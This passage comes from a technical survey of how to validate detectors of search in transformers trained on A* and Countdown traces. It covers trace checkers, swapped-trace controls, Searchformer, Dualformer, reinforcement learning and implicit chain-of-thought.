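| Depth-first | S, A, C, D, G | S, A, C, D, G | S–A–D–G |
| Breadth-first | S, A, B, C, D, G | S, A, B, C, D, G | S–B–G |

A test problem can therefore support the claim that a model runs A* only if the rival algorithms would behave differently from A* on it, and the difference would show up in what the detector measures. On the altered map, each of the four algorithms has a different order of expansion, but three return the same route. A behavioural test based only on routes could therefore rule out only depth-first search on that map.

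Researchers should also separately score the steps where the algorithms make different choices. If greedy search and A* make the same choice at 95% of steps, a model that runs greedy search will match A* 95% of the time.

Large random mazes are a much harder test than these small examples because they contain many positions with different f values. Lehnert and colleagues' models usually reproduced deterministic A* exactly on such mazes, whereas a model running greedy or depth-first search would have failed wherever its choices differed from A*'s. This is good evidence that the models make A*'s choices, but it doesn't establish that they do so by comparing everything on the open list.

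These grids allow a shortcut. Each step adds 1 to g and raises or lowers the Manhattan distance h by 1, so f either stays the same or rises by 2. Suppose A* breaks ties in favour of the lowest h, which is consistent with the 3-by-3 trace. When it expands a position and finds a new neighbour closer to the goal, that neighbour has the same f and a lower h. The expanded position had the lowest f on the open list and the lowest h among those tied with it, so nothing already on the list can rank ahead of the new neighbour, and only another new neighbour can tie with it.

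A model could exploit this by always moving to a new position closer to the goal, if there is one, and using the open list only when there isn't. It would write the same trace as A* without using most of the search state at many steps, so premise 2 would be false at those steps. A probe that failed to find the open list there might be working correctly. The informative steps are those where A* has to return to an older position.

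### Scoring a detector

A detector gives a *false positive* when it finds search in a model that doesn't search, and a *false negative* when it misses search in a model that does. Measuring how often each error occurs requires some models that search and some that don't. If researchers test only on trace-trained models and assume they all search, a detector that always gives a positive result will get a perfect score.

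Researchers also have to decide which kind of search the detector is meant to find. The stepwise model searches in the text it writes but not internally, so a detector of internal search should return a negative result. A researcher who labels the model "searches" because it learned from A* traces will count that correct result as an error.

Labels taken from the training data can give the worse of two detectors the higher score. Suppose a researcher labels 20 trace-trained models as doing written search, but five are reciting models. Against these labels, a perfect detector of written search scores 75%, because it gives only 15 positive results, while a detector that merely recognises the format of A* traces gives 20 and scores 100%.

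Some answer-only models may search internally, so they are unreliable negative examples. An apparent false positive on one of them could be a correct detection.

Testing one model on more problems gives a more precise picture only of that model. He et al. tested a method for evaluating claims about circuits in GPT-2 models. In this method, a researcher tests many candidate sets of components on a batch of prompts and accepts the claim if any set appears to pass. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, the method still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

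Testing a trained model on more problems can't show whether another training run would have produced the same mechanism. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In five language models that differed only in their random seed, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads had two heads in some models and three in others under the stricter of two thresholds.

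Different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. This variation matters for validating methods of circuit analysis, because a method that succeeds on one circuit may fail on another that carries out the same algorithm.

Thousands of problems run on one trained model are therefore still one model. They can show how accurately a probe reads that model's open list, because each step supplies a new case with its own label. They can't show how often the probe would work on newly trained models. If a detector gives the right verdict on n independently trained models and makes no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for models of that kind is

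1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector makes no errors on a set of test models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate depends on how many models were tested. For one model the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It is 45% for five models, the number of times Lehnert and colleagues repeated most of their experiments, and about 10% for 30. These figures assume that the researcher has labelled every model correctly. They also apply only to models trained in the same way, so five correct verdicts on one design are weak evidence about the detector's error rate on models with a different architecture or different training mazes.

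## How faithfully trained models follow the taught procedure

Premise 1 is that a trace-trained model writes traces that obey the rules of the taught algorithm. It is the easiest of the four premises to test, because a program can replay a trace and look for illegal steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) wrote such a checker for A* and ran it on models they had trained on mazes. They revised the paper in 2026, changing both the experiments and the checker's rules.

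### The models and the checker

Stechly and colleagues took the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid, using the same trace format as Lehnert and colleagues.

One model was trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells without doubling back. Another was trained on Searchformer-style mazes, which follow Lehnert and colleagues in placing walls at random and can contain loops. The tests covered both kinds of maze, two other loop-free kinds, and cave-like mazes carved by a random "drunkard's walk".

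The checker reads a trace from the beginning and updates its own open and closed lists at each `create` and `close` entry. The revised paper sorts failures into seven categories, counting only the first illegal step in each trace because one mistake tends to make later steps illegal too. A formatting error anywhere puts the whole trace in the parsing category.

| Error | What triggers it | Wilson model | Searchformer-style model |
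|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Part of the trace isn't a well-formed `create` or `close` entry | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Not in open list | The trace closes a position that isn't on the open list | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The trace is legal, but the plan doesn't follow from it | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Wall exploration | The trace explores a wall cell | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends without closing the goal | 0.1% | 0.8% |
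| Already closed | The trace tries to close a position a second time | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Invalid neighbour | The trace creates a position that isn't next to the one just closed | 0% | 0.1% |
| No error | | 42.6% | 39.7% |

The percentages are shares of all responses, including those with wrong plans. They appear to pool the five kinds of test maze, including four that each model had not trained on.

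### Valid traces need not be A* traces

The revised list doesn't require the position being closed to have the lowest f, or the g and h values to be correct. The order of expansion separates A* from other graph searches, so a trace can pass without following A*.

On the map of six towns, suppose a trace expands S, which puts A and B on the open list with f values of 4 and 7. It then closes B, creates G and closes G, and the plan is S–B–G. The trace breaks none of the seven rules, and the plan counts as correct because Stechly and colleagues require only that a plan can be carried out and ends at the goal. But this route costs 8, and A* would have expanded A first and returned the route that costs 5.

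A *valid* trace in the revised paper is therefore a legal graph search that reaches the goal and agrees with the plan. Breadth-first, depth-first and greedy search could all produce one. On Wilson mazes, the plan doesn't help distinguish between them, since these mazes have no loops and so only one route to the goal.

The earlier version of the paper did list an error for closing a position while another on the open list had a lower f. In that version, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes was tested on new Wilson mazes, and the traces for 95.2% of its correct answers passed the checker. If the checker enforced the rule as described, the model usually followed A*'s order. This is better evidence that a model followed A* than the higher figures in the revision, although it comes from a weaker model that solved only about half of the mazes.

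### How often the traces are valid

The revised paper's Wilson model gave a correct plan for 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those plans came with a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model gave a correct plan for 56.2% of new Searchformer-style mazes, and 81.1% of those plans came with a valid trace. Overall, about 78.1% of the Wilson model's responses and 45.6% of the Searchformer-style model's had both a correct plan and a valid trace.

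The second result varies between training runs. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, accuracy rose to 64.9%. They report 58.9% validity for this run, but that looks like a share of all responses, not just the correct ones. If so, the comparable figure is about 91%.

They describe the link between valid traces and correct plans as loose, but it appears fairly tight in their results, at least for the Searchformer-style model. When its error counts are combined with its accuracy on each kind of test maze, a correct plan follows about 97% of the error-free traces and about 10% of the others. The link is partly built into the check, since an error-free trace must reach the goal and match the plan. But a researcher could still learn a lot from the checker's result about whether a particular response is right.

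The mismatch category is relevant to premise 3, that the answer depends on the search. About one in six of the Wilson model's otherwise legal traces came with a plan that did not follow from the trace. Such a plan might be another good route in a maze with loops, but the model still did not take it directly from the trace.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lehnert and colleagues, whose models reproduced the entire response of deterministic A* on more than 90% of test mazes. Exact match is a much stricter test than the checker, and any exact copy of an A* trace would pass the checker. Yet when Stechly and colleagues re-tested those models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters, they found a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces at every size.

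The most likely explanation is that the re-test used the models trained on randomised A*, which the exact-match result doesn't cover. Stechly and colleagues scored 6,400 responses per run, which would be 64 for each of 100 mazes, and Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 responses per maze from their randomised models. This is an inference, because the variant isn't named in the description of the re-test. Faulty training data can't account for much, since Stechly and colleagues found errors in fewer than 1% of the original traces.

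If the explanation is right, the two findings are compatible, and the deterministic models are better for testing detectors of A*. Either way, faithfulness differs so much between models that researchers can't infer it from the training recipe and have to measure it in each model.

### Longer searches and scattered records

Stechly and colleagues found that trace validity fell from 87.9% to 51.8% on longer problems. Some decline is inevitable because a longer trace has more steps that can go wrong. But if the risk of error were the same at every step, a drop this large would require traces about five times as long. If the traces grew by less than that, the model must also have made more errors per step.

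The earlier version of the paper reports a more extreme case. A model trained on A* traces for 50,000 Sokoban puzzles solved only 1.1% of test puzzles whose solutions were longer than the training average, and it produced no valid trace for any puzzle it solved. A model trained only on answers solved 18.1%. Lehnert and colleagues' much smaller trace-trained model solved more than 90% of its test puzzles, so models can learn from Sokoban traces. But a researcher can't assume that a trace-trained model still follows its algorithm on harder problems.

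Length matters partly because the same local step can occur early in one trace and thousands of tokens later in another. A transformer needs a *positional encoding* to tell where each token is in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues compared absolute encodings, which mark a token's place from the start of the sequence, with rotary encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens. Moving a stretch of text later changes how its tokens attend to one another under an absolute encoding, but not under a rotary one. In 25 of 27 matched pairs of their Countdown models, the rotary version was more accurate. In one large, shallow design trained on mixed breadth-first and depth-first traces, accuracy was 54.3% with rotary encodings and 42.2% with absolute ones. Qwen2.5 already uses rotary encodings, so Stechly and colleagues' models must lose validity on longer problems for some other reason.

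The way a trace records the search state may affect how faithfully a model follows the taught procedure. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to list the nodes of random 20-node trees in either breadth-first or depth-first order. Both orders follow fixed rules, but the models took much longer to learn the depth-first one.

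Breadth-first search takes nodes from a queue that is written into the trace, so the model can find the next node nearby in the text. In depth-first search, the model returns to a node each time it finishes one of the branches below it, and must decide whether the node has any unvisited children. The earlier visits to its children may be far apart in the text, with whole branches written between them. The trace contains all the information, but the model has to collect it from many places, a problem Phua and colleagues call *scattered retrieval*.

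They measured the effect on star trees, which have one root and k children with nothing below them. To know when it has finished, the model must establish that it has visited all k. If it retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and the errors are independent, then it gets all of them right with probability

r^k.

With r = 0.99, the formula gives an accuracy of 96% for four children, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. Phua and colleagues estimated r from trees with four children and found that accuracy on larger trees roughly followed the formula but departed from it at 128 children.

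The formula is not a fixed limit on what a transformer can do, since models trained on the plain depth-first traces at k = 64 still reached at least 99.9% accuracy when training converged. They needed about 20 passes through the data to reach 99%, while models whose traces listed the visited children at every return needed fewer than 10. Scattered records therefore make the procedure slow to learn at this size. The traces with lists were about 16 times as long as the plain ones (7,402 tokens against 455). With 128 children, learning was even harder, and extra memory tokens did not help.

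The entries that determine the open list in an A* trace are also spread over the whole trace. After formatting errors, the most common failure in Stechly and colleagues' models was closing a position that wasn't on the open list, which is an error that failed retrieval would produce. Countdown traces make retrieval easier because they repeat the current numbers at every return to an earlier node. That may be why depth-first traces did not put Zhang and colleagues' models at a disadvantage.

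The obvious way to make a model follow the procedure more faithfully is to write the whole search state into the trace at every step. But this makes the model a weaker test case for probes, as with Yang and colleagues' maze pictures, because the model doesn't have to assemble the state itself. A researcher who wants the model to assemble the state has to accept a somewhat less faithful model.

### Traces from the wrong maze

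A model could also learn to produce A*-like text that has nothing to do with the problem. Stechly and colleagues deliberately trained such models, called *swapped-trace models*, by shuffling the traces in the training set. Each maze came with the A* trace of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct plan for the original maze.

None of the swapped-trace model's traces were valid, since they described searches of other mazes. About 60% failed by closing a position that wasn't on the open list, generally because the trace started from the wrong position. Most of the rest failed by moving into a wall. But the swapped-trace models solved more mazes than the models trained on correct traces: 83.3% against 79.9% on Wilson mazes, and 89.1% against 56.2% on Searchformer-style mazes. The gap on Searchformer-style mazes remained with different initial weights (86.8% against 64.9%), and a different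 shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the training run. In the earlier version of the paper, also with 500,000 Wilson mazes, the swapped-trace model solved 70.3% and the correct-trace model 31.9%, which was less than a correct-trace model of the same design solved after training on a tenth of the data. Something in that run evidently hurt the correct-trace model's performance, and most of the gap is gone in the revised version.

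Formatting errors may explain part of the remaining difference. The correct-trace models made them in 31–36% of all responses, and the swapped-trace models in only 4–10%. A correct-trace model has to keep a long record consistent with a particular maze, and after a mistake it must continue from text unlike anything it saw in training. A swapped-trace model can write any plausible trace, so it is less likely to go wrong before it reaches the plan. If this is the cause, the higher score is weak evidence about whether searching helps.

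#### A control for style, with an unknown mechanism

Swapped-trace models are reliable negative examples for detectors of written search, because their output looks like A* but is not a search of the maze in the prompt. If a detector reports written search in both a correct-trace model and a swapped-trace model, it is probably responding to the format.

The same model still solves most of the new mazes it is given, so it finds the routes somehow, and labeling it "no search" in general would be a mistake. In the earlier experiments with 50,000 Wilson mazes, an answer-only model solved just 4.0% and a swapped-trace model 51.6%, so the irrelevant traces helped. They may do so by giving the model more computation. The model runs a forward pass for every token, and later tokens can attend to the activations from those passes, so it could work on the real maze internally while it writes coordinates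 from an imaginary one. Alternatively, learning to predict traces may teach the model general facts about grids, such as which cells are adjacent, which it then uses to write the plan. The first explanation might involve internal search and the second need not, and we can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

The model might even keep an open list for the imaginary maze, because it learned from proper A* runs, and continuing one convincingly requires keeping track of which positions have been created and closed. The checker doesn't test for this, because it compares each trace only with the maze in the prompt. A probe may therefore correctly detect an open list in a swapped-trace model even though the list has no bearing on the answer. Premise 2 could then be true of the text the model writes while premise 3 is false.

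Mixtures of correct and swapped traces provide intermediate cases. Stechly and colleagues trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces swapped. Before any reinforcement learning, the three models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes, with valid traces for 84.9%, 81.2% and 30.3% of their correct answers. The last two models are especially useful for testing whether a detector tracks written search or only accuracy, because they are almost equally accurate but one writes valid traces far more often.

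#### What the swapped traces imply about the others

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a trace's benefit depends little on its meaning. They suggest that intermediate tokens may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same group, extend the argument to large reasoning models in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They report that accuracy is high when all the traces are correct or all are swapped, and dips when the two are mixed. They take this as a sign that models benefit from a consistent pattern to fit. They accept that some intermediate text may be interpretable as reasoning, but argue that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

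The swapped-trace result shows that better accuracy after training on A* traces is not evidence that a model has learned to use A*. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a correct-trace model uses its trace. Two models can solve the same mazes by different means, so the swapped-trace model's success without a relevant trace doesn't show that the correct-trace model makes no use of its own. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the correct-trace model's trace and see whether the plan changes accordingly.

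These models can still be used to test detectors even if the link is loose on average. A validation study doesn't need every response to be faithful, as long as the researcher can identify the ones that are. The Wilson model produces many faithful responses on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of its correct answers have valid traces. Faithful responses are less common on unfamiliar mazes and longer problems, where a detector's reliability is also most in doubt.

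An experiment with a pretrained model led to a different conclusion about how much correct traces matter. Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. The table shows the share of correct plans on Wilson mazes and on two unfamiliar kinds of maze.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first mazes | Drunkard's walk |
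|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Here, training on correct traces gave higher accuracy than training on swapped traces for every kind of maze tested. Training on swapped traces was usually no better than training without traces. The model trained on correct traces produced valid traces for all of its correct answers on Wilson and depth-first mazes, but for only 33.7% of its correct answers on drunkard's-walk mazes. Stechly and colleagues call these results preliminary but take them as a sign that their findings carry over to pretrained models. The swapped-trace model still produced no valid traces, but it no longer had an advantage in accuracy.

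These three models are close to ideal for testing detectors because their scores on Wilson mazes are nearly the same, but only one of them writes a valid search of the maze in the prompt. The answer-only model may still search internally. Its high score may also come from earlier training on mazes, as Stechly and colleagues note, in which case it would only need to learn the answer format.

In the example English trace that the paper prints, g (the cost so far) and h (the heuristic) are swapped, so cost labels from the English traces should be checked before use. The search starts at (16,16) and ends at (8,8), but the first entry gives the start a cost so far of 16 and a heuristic of 0. The other entries shown have the same reversal. The sum f is unaffected, so A* would make the same choices, and the listed rules wouldn't detect the swap. But a probe trained on the values labelled "g" in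 this text would learn to read h.

### How wrong labels distort a detector's score

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 correct responses from a model like the Searchformer-style one and labels them all "followed the taught search" because the model was trained on A* traces. If 81% of the responses have valid traces, 190 of the labels are wrong. A perfect detector would correctly reject those 190 responses, but scoring it against the labels would count them as misses and put its accuracy at 81%.

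As in the earlier example of 20 models, a worse detector can get a higher score. Let a be the share of faithful responses that a detector accepts, and b the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Its apparent accuracy is

0.81a + 0.19(1 − b).

The second term raises the detector's apparent accuracy when it accepts unfaithful responses. A detector with a and b both at 0.95 is right 95% of the time but appears to be only 78% accurate. One with a = 0.98 and b = 0.20 is right only 83% of the time but appears to be 95% accurate. Testing more responses won't help, because the new labels will be wrong just as often.

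The checker removes most of this error, since the researcher can label each response by its own trace. But a trace can pass and still depart from A*, so a detector meant to find A* specifically needs a stricter test, such as comparing every `close` entry with the choices A* could have made at that point. A failed trace also doesn't rule out search. The failure may be one malformed entry after hundreds of legal steps, and the model may have tracked the open list correctly until then. For a detector that works step by step, such as a probe for the open list, the researcher can keep the labels before the first error and discard the rest.

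## How further training shortens or replaces the taught procedure

Once a model has learned to imitate a solver, researchers often train it further to shorten its traces or raise its accuracy. They usually select responses for this training by their answers, without checking whether the steps follow the taught rules. The model can therefore end up running a different algorithm that the researchers don't know.

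### Searchformer's shortening loop

Lehnert and colleagues started with their smallest trace-trained Sokoban model, which had learned from randomised A*. They then repeated a procedure that they call *search dynamics bootstrapping*:

1. The model writes 32 responses to each training puzzle.
2. A program finds the shortest response that ends in an optimal plan, meaning one with the fewest moves.
3. If this response is shorter than the original A* response, it goes into the new training set. Otherwise the original does.
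4. The model trains for another 10,000 steps on the new set.

The last column of the table gives the length of A*'s trace divided by the length of the model's shortest trace for the same puzzle, so a figure above 1 means the model's trace is shorter.

| Model | Puzzles solved optimally | A* length ÷ model length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| After round 1 | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| After round 2 | 93.4% | 1.18 |
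| After round 3 | 93.7% | 1.34 |

When the final model found an optimal plan, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 26.8% fewer search steps", but the researchers counted tokens, so a model that considered as many positions as before and wrote down fewer of them would show the same reduction. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in length, because it is only 2.9 points and the two accuracies being compared each have a standard error of 1.6.

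*Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) later reported a smaller reduction. The imitating model's traces averaged 3,600 tokens, and the averages after the loop's three rounds were 3,785, 3,507 and 3,283, a final reduction of about 9%. These averages include all responses, while Lehnert and colleagues counted only those with optimal plans. This may explain part of the difference, because failed searches can run very long.

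Lehnert and colleagues write that the final model "no longer imitates A* search" and has discovered a new way to plan, but elsewhere in the paper they say it robustly follows the steps of a symbolic planner. We can't tell from their scores which description is right, because they measured the plans and the length of the traces but not whether the steps were legal. The loop didn't check legality either, so an illegal trace could enter the training set if it was short and ended in an optimal plan.

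### What a shorter trace could mean

The model may still be following A*. Randomised A* writes traces of different lengths for the same puzzle, depending on how it breaks ties. Picking the shortest of 32 responses favours tie-breaks that happened to give short traces, and the model could learn which ones tend to do so. But tie-breaking can shorten a trace only so far, because A* always takes an open position with the lowest f. If a trace takes the goal while another open position has a lower f, the model has departed from A*.

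There are at least three other explanations. The model may have learned a better estimate of the remaining distance, so it expands fewer useless positions. It may consider the same positions but write down only some of them. Or it may do part of the search in its activations and write down only the rest.

The map of six towns shows how hard these are to tell apart. A* closes S, A, C, D and G there, and its trace has 11 `create` and `close` events. There are no ties, so tie-breaking can't shorten the trace.

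| What changed | Possible trace on the map | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Better distance estimate | Never closes C, because the model can tell that it is a dead end (10 events) | Legal, but breaks the lowest-f rule if the trace still gives the old h for C |
| Skipped record | Closes D without a `create` event for it (10 events) | Illegal, because D isn't on the open list |
| Search in the activations | Lists only S, A, D and G (8 events) | Legal, and obeys the lowest-f rule |

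The 8-event trace passes even the stricter test because its open list never holds more than one town. Only a check for missing neighbours would flag it, since A* would also have produced `create` events for B and C. A model that had learned the route by association could write the same 8 events. A shorter trace could therefore reflect more efficient written search, internal search, or less search of any kind.

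Su and colleagues describe Searchformer's shorter traces as "sketching the search process", which favours the explanation that the model skips records. But they don't report how often it does this, and the other explanations could also be partly true.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score typically depends only on the final answer. Stechly and colleagues applied a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization to their maze models, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had already been trained on. They tested *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the weights, from three points in this training.

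The table below shows the results for the Searchformer-style model on its own kind of maze. The last two columns follow from multiplying the first two percentages.

| Checkpoint | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% | 10.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 28.6% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% | 50.4% |

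Validity fell in both halves of the training. Up to checkpoint 70, it fell because most of the correct responses the model gained had invalid traces, though the number with valid traces also rose. After that, the share of responses with a correct plan and a valid trace dropped by 15 points. The model must have stopped writing valid traces for some mazes where it once had, so the training was now replacing the taught procedure on problems the model could already solve.

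The errors hint at what replaced the taught procedure. Across all the kinds of test maze, the share of responses whose first error was closing a position that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. Skipping `create` events would produce this error. Some of the rise could come from a drop in formatting errors, which hide any other error in the same trace, but they fell by only 9.4 points. A researcher could test whether skipped `create` events explain the rise by checking whether the unlisted positions were next to ones the trace had already closed. If so, A* would have created them, and the model may have kept track of them without writing them down. If they were scattered around the maze, it would be hard to call the trace an abbreviated search.

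On Wilson mazes, by contrast, the Wilson model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and 97–98% of its correct responses still had valid traces. One possible reason is that almost all the rewarded responses already had valid traces, so the training had few invalid ones to reinforce. On the other mazes, about a fifth of the correct responses had invalid traces from the start.

Models trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces partly support this explanation. All the results below are for Wilson mazes.

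| Share of swapped traces in the first training | Accuracy, checkpoint 0 → 140 | Validity among correct plans, checkpoint 0 → 140 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The model with the most valid traces became more faithful, and the one with the fewest became less so. But the half-swapped model and the Searchformer-style model both started at about 81% validity, which then fell by 8 points in one and 38 in the other, so initial validity can't be the whole explanation. The kind of maze may also matter, since a maze with loops has several routes to the goal, and a trace with errors may be more likely to end in a usable plan.

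Reinforcement learning also improved the fully swapped models, to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on Searchformer-style ones. They still wrote no valid traces, so the training didn't restore the connection between the trace and the maze.

### Self-improvement in Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues tried two methods to get their Countdown model to go beyond the twelve solvers it had learned from. With Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), they trained the model on 100,000 correct searches it had generated on its training problems, and repeated this three times. With Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length. STaR raised accuracy on new problems by about 5 points and APA by about 6. Both models also made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer states before reaching a solution.

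APA normally limits how far a model can drift by penalising differences from a reference copy. Three times, when accuracy stopped improving, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model. Each replacement allowed the model to move further from the behaviour it had learned from the solvers. By the end, the states it visited overlapped less with those the solvers visited than the original model's states had.

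The improved models solved about 36% of a set of 10,000 training problems that had gone unsolved when the dataset was made. This is weak evidence of a new strategy, because another of the twelve solvers might have succeeded on the same problems. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the solvers could solve, which requires a search that differs from all twelve. But a model could do this by combining familiar strategies or by accidentally keeping a branch that a solver would have discarded, so neither result identifies the new procedure.

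In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) changed the training searches by inserting steps from a known solution into searches where their Countdown model had failed. Suppose the model has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, and has tried 2 × 5 and then 2 × 3 without success. The program replaces 2 × 3 = 6 with the correct first step, 2 + 3 = 5, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue from 5 and 5. If the model fails again, the program can insert the next correct step in the same way.

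The researchers trained the model on text that placed correct steps after some of the model's own failures. When they gave it only the start of the solution as a hint, it solved 72.8% of training problems with one correct step and 92.1% with two. But the resulting text was unlike what the model would normally write, and they were concerned that training on it would damage the model's ability to search. Including the failures made the text more natural to the model. After training on the text with failures and a further round of reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of new problems with familiar targets and 73% with unfamiliar ones, about 20 points more than before.

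Guided training weakens the link between the text and any search algorithm. The program inserted 2 + 3 into the edited search because it was correct, not because of anything in the search state, though the text reads as if the model found it by exploring. A model trained on such examples may learn to guess good steps from the numbers alone, and a probe for the original solvers' heuristics could fail on it for that reason.

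### Removing parts of the trace on purpose

With Searchformer, researchers have to work out afterwards what the model left out. Su and colleagues instead chose what to remove from the A* traces. Their model, Dualformer, trains on randomly shortened versions of each trace:

- Level 1 removes every `close` event.
- Level 2 also removes the g and h values.
- Level 3 also removes a random 30% of the `create` events.
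- Level 4 removes the whole trace, leaving only the plan.

Training on mazes used the full trace 45% of the time, each of levels 1 to 3 about 17% of the time, and level 4 the remaining 5%. A user can choose whether the model writes a trace by supplying the first token of the response, which is `create` for a trace or `plan` for an immediate answer.

Su and colleagues describe level 1 as a way for the model to bypass the computation of the closed list, but deleting the record does not remove the need for that computation. The next `create` events in the shortened trace are still the neighbours of whichever position A* expanded, so the model must work out that position to predict them correctly. At level 2, it must do so without any written costs to compare. The original solver's log still contains everything the program removed, so a researcher could use it to label the hidden steps and test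 a probe for them.

On 30-by-30 mazes, Dualformer found an optimal plan in at least one of 64 tries for 97.6% of mazes when it wrote a trace, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces. Its traces were also shorter, at 854 tokens compared with 1,538. When it answered without a trace, its success rate was 80.0%, compared with 30.0% for a model of the same size trained only on answers. Models trained on a mixture of complete traces and bare answers did worse in both modes, so training on partly shortened traces evidently helped.

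Dualformer's immediate answers are the more interesting case for detectors of internal search. The same weights can solve a maze with or without a written trace, which allows a closer comparison than two separately trained models would. In the immediate mode, Dualformer produced about 18 different correct plans per maze, compared with fewer than 2 for the answer-only model. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that Dualformer learned the structure of the mazes, while the answer-only model may have memorised plans. That seems plausible, but a model could represent a maze's structure well enough to produce many routes without comparing them.

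Even with a trace, Dualformer's procedure is much less general than A*. A version trained on 20-by-20 mazes with 30–50% walls solved every test maze in that range but none with 10% or 20% walls. A* works at any wall density. Su and colleagues suggest that the shorter maze descriptions confused the model. They give no results on these mazes for a model trained on complete traces, so the failure may not come from shortening the traces.

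### From written steps to hidden ones

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the written steps gradually. Their model first learns to write out its reasoning before the answer. Training then deletes a few tokens from the beginning of the reasoning, lets the model adjust, and deletes a few more, until only the answer is left. If x is the problem, z₁ to zₘ are the reasoning tokens and y is the answer, the loss after s deletions is

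−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

Each deletion suddenly makes the task harder, so the deletion schedule affects how well the training works. Deng and colleagues reset part of the optimizer's state after each deletion and occasionally removed extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than deleting 8, and deleting from the end of the reasoning worked less well than deleting from the start.

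With this method, the language model GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. When trained only on answers, it got none right. On grade-school word problems, the larger model Mistral 7B reached 51% accuracy, compared with 38% when trained only on answers and 68% with written steps.

Deng and colleagues didn't test a search task, but their method could be applied to A* traces. Detector research needs the kind of model this would produce, one that writes no search but may have learned from known examples to do one internally. Models from the intermediate stages of training could also be tested. Suppose training has deleted the first seven events of the trace for the six-town map, so that the correct response begins with `close C`. C is a dead end, so finding the route would not by itself lead a model to write this event. If a model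 starts with the right event on many new maps like this one, it has probably worked out where A* would be after the missing steps.

That check is no longer possible once the last event is gone from the trace, and the finished model may not be running A* at all. Much of long multiplication can happen in parallel because the partial products don't depend on one another, but each expansion in A* depends on the result of the one before. Su and colleagues found that complete maze traces averaged 1,538 tokens, or about 300 events, and their maze models had the same design as Lehnert and colleagues' six-layer ones. A step-by-step copy of such a search is unlikely to fit into a single forward pass. The model would probably have to find a different method, perhaps tracing back from the goal, or else learn associations. Its training history would make internal search more plausible but would not establish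 it.

A later method, *SIM-CoT* (2025), trains a model to reason in hidden steps and supervises each step separately, which makes training more stable. For a search task, this would give a researcher a known target for each hidden step, whereas Deng and colleagues' method does not specify how the model should organise the missing computation.

### Checkpoints as a graded series

All of these methods produce a series of related models if the researcher saves checkpoints during training. The checkpoints share an architecture and a starting point, so a change in a detector's results between them is easier to interpret than a difference in results between unrelated models.

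Stechly and colleagues' two series would work well together as tests of a detector. Accuracy rises in both, but trace validity falls in the Searchformer-style series and barely changes in the Wilson series. A detector that responds only to accuracy would report more search over time in both, while one that responds to trace validity would report less in the first and about the same amount in the second. Deng and colleagues' partly trained models could form a similar series for hidden steps. On eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't internalize all the steps, but a checkpoint that still wrote some of them had over 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote every step.

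Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent models, and the later ones also lack reliable labels. If a detector still detects search at checkpoint 140 of the Searchformer-style series, the detector may be wrong, or the model may still be searching but leaving records out of its trace. Invalid traces can't show which explanation is right. Even a valid trace is weaker evidence of search than it was at the start, because the further training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model reached them.

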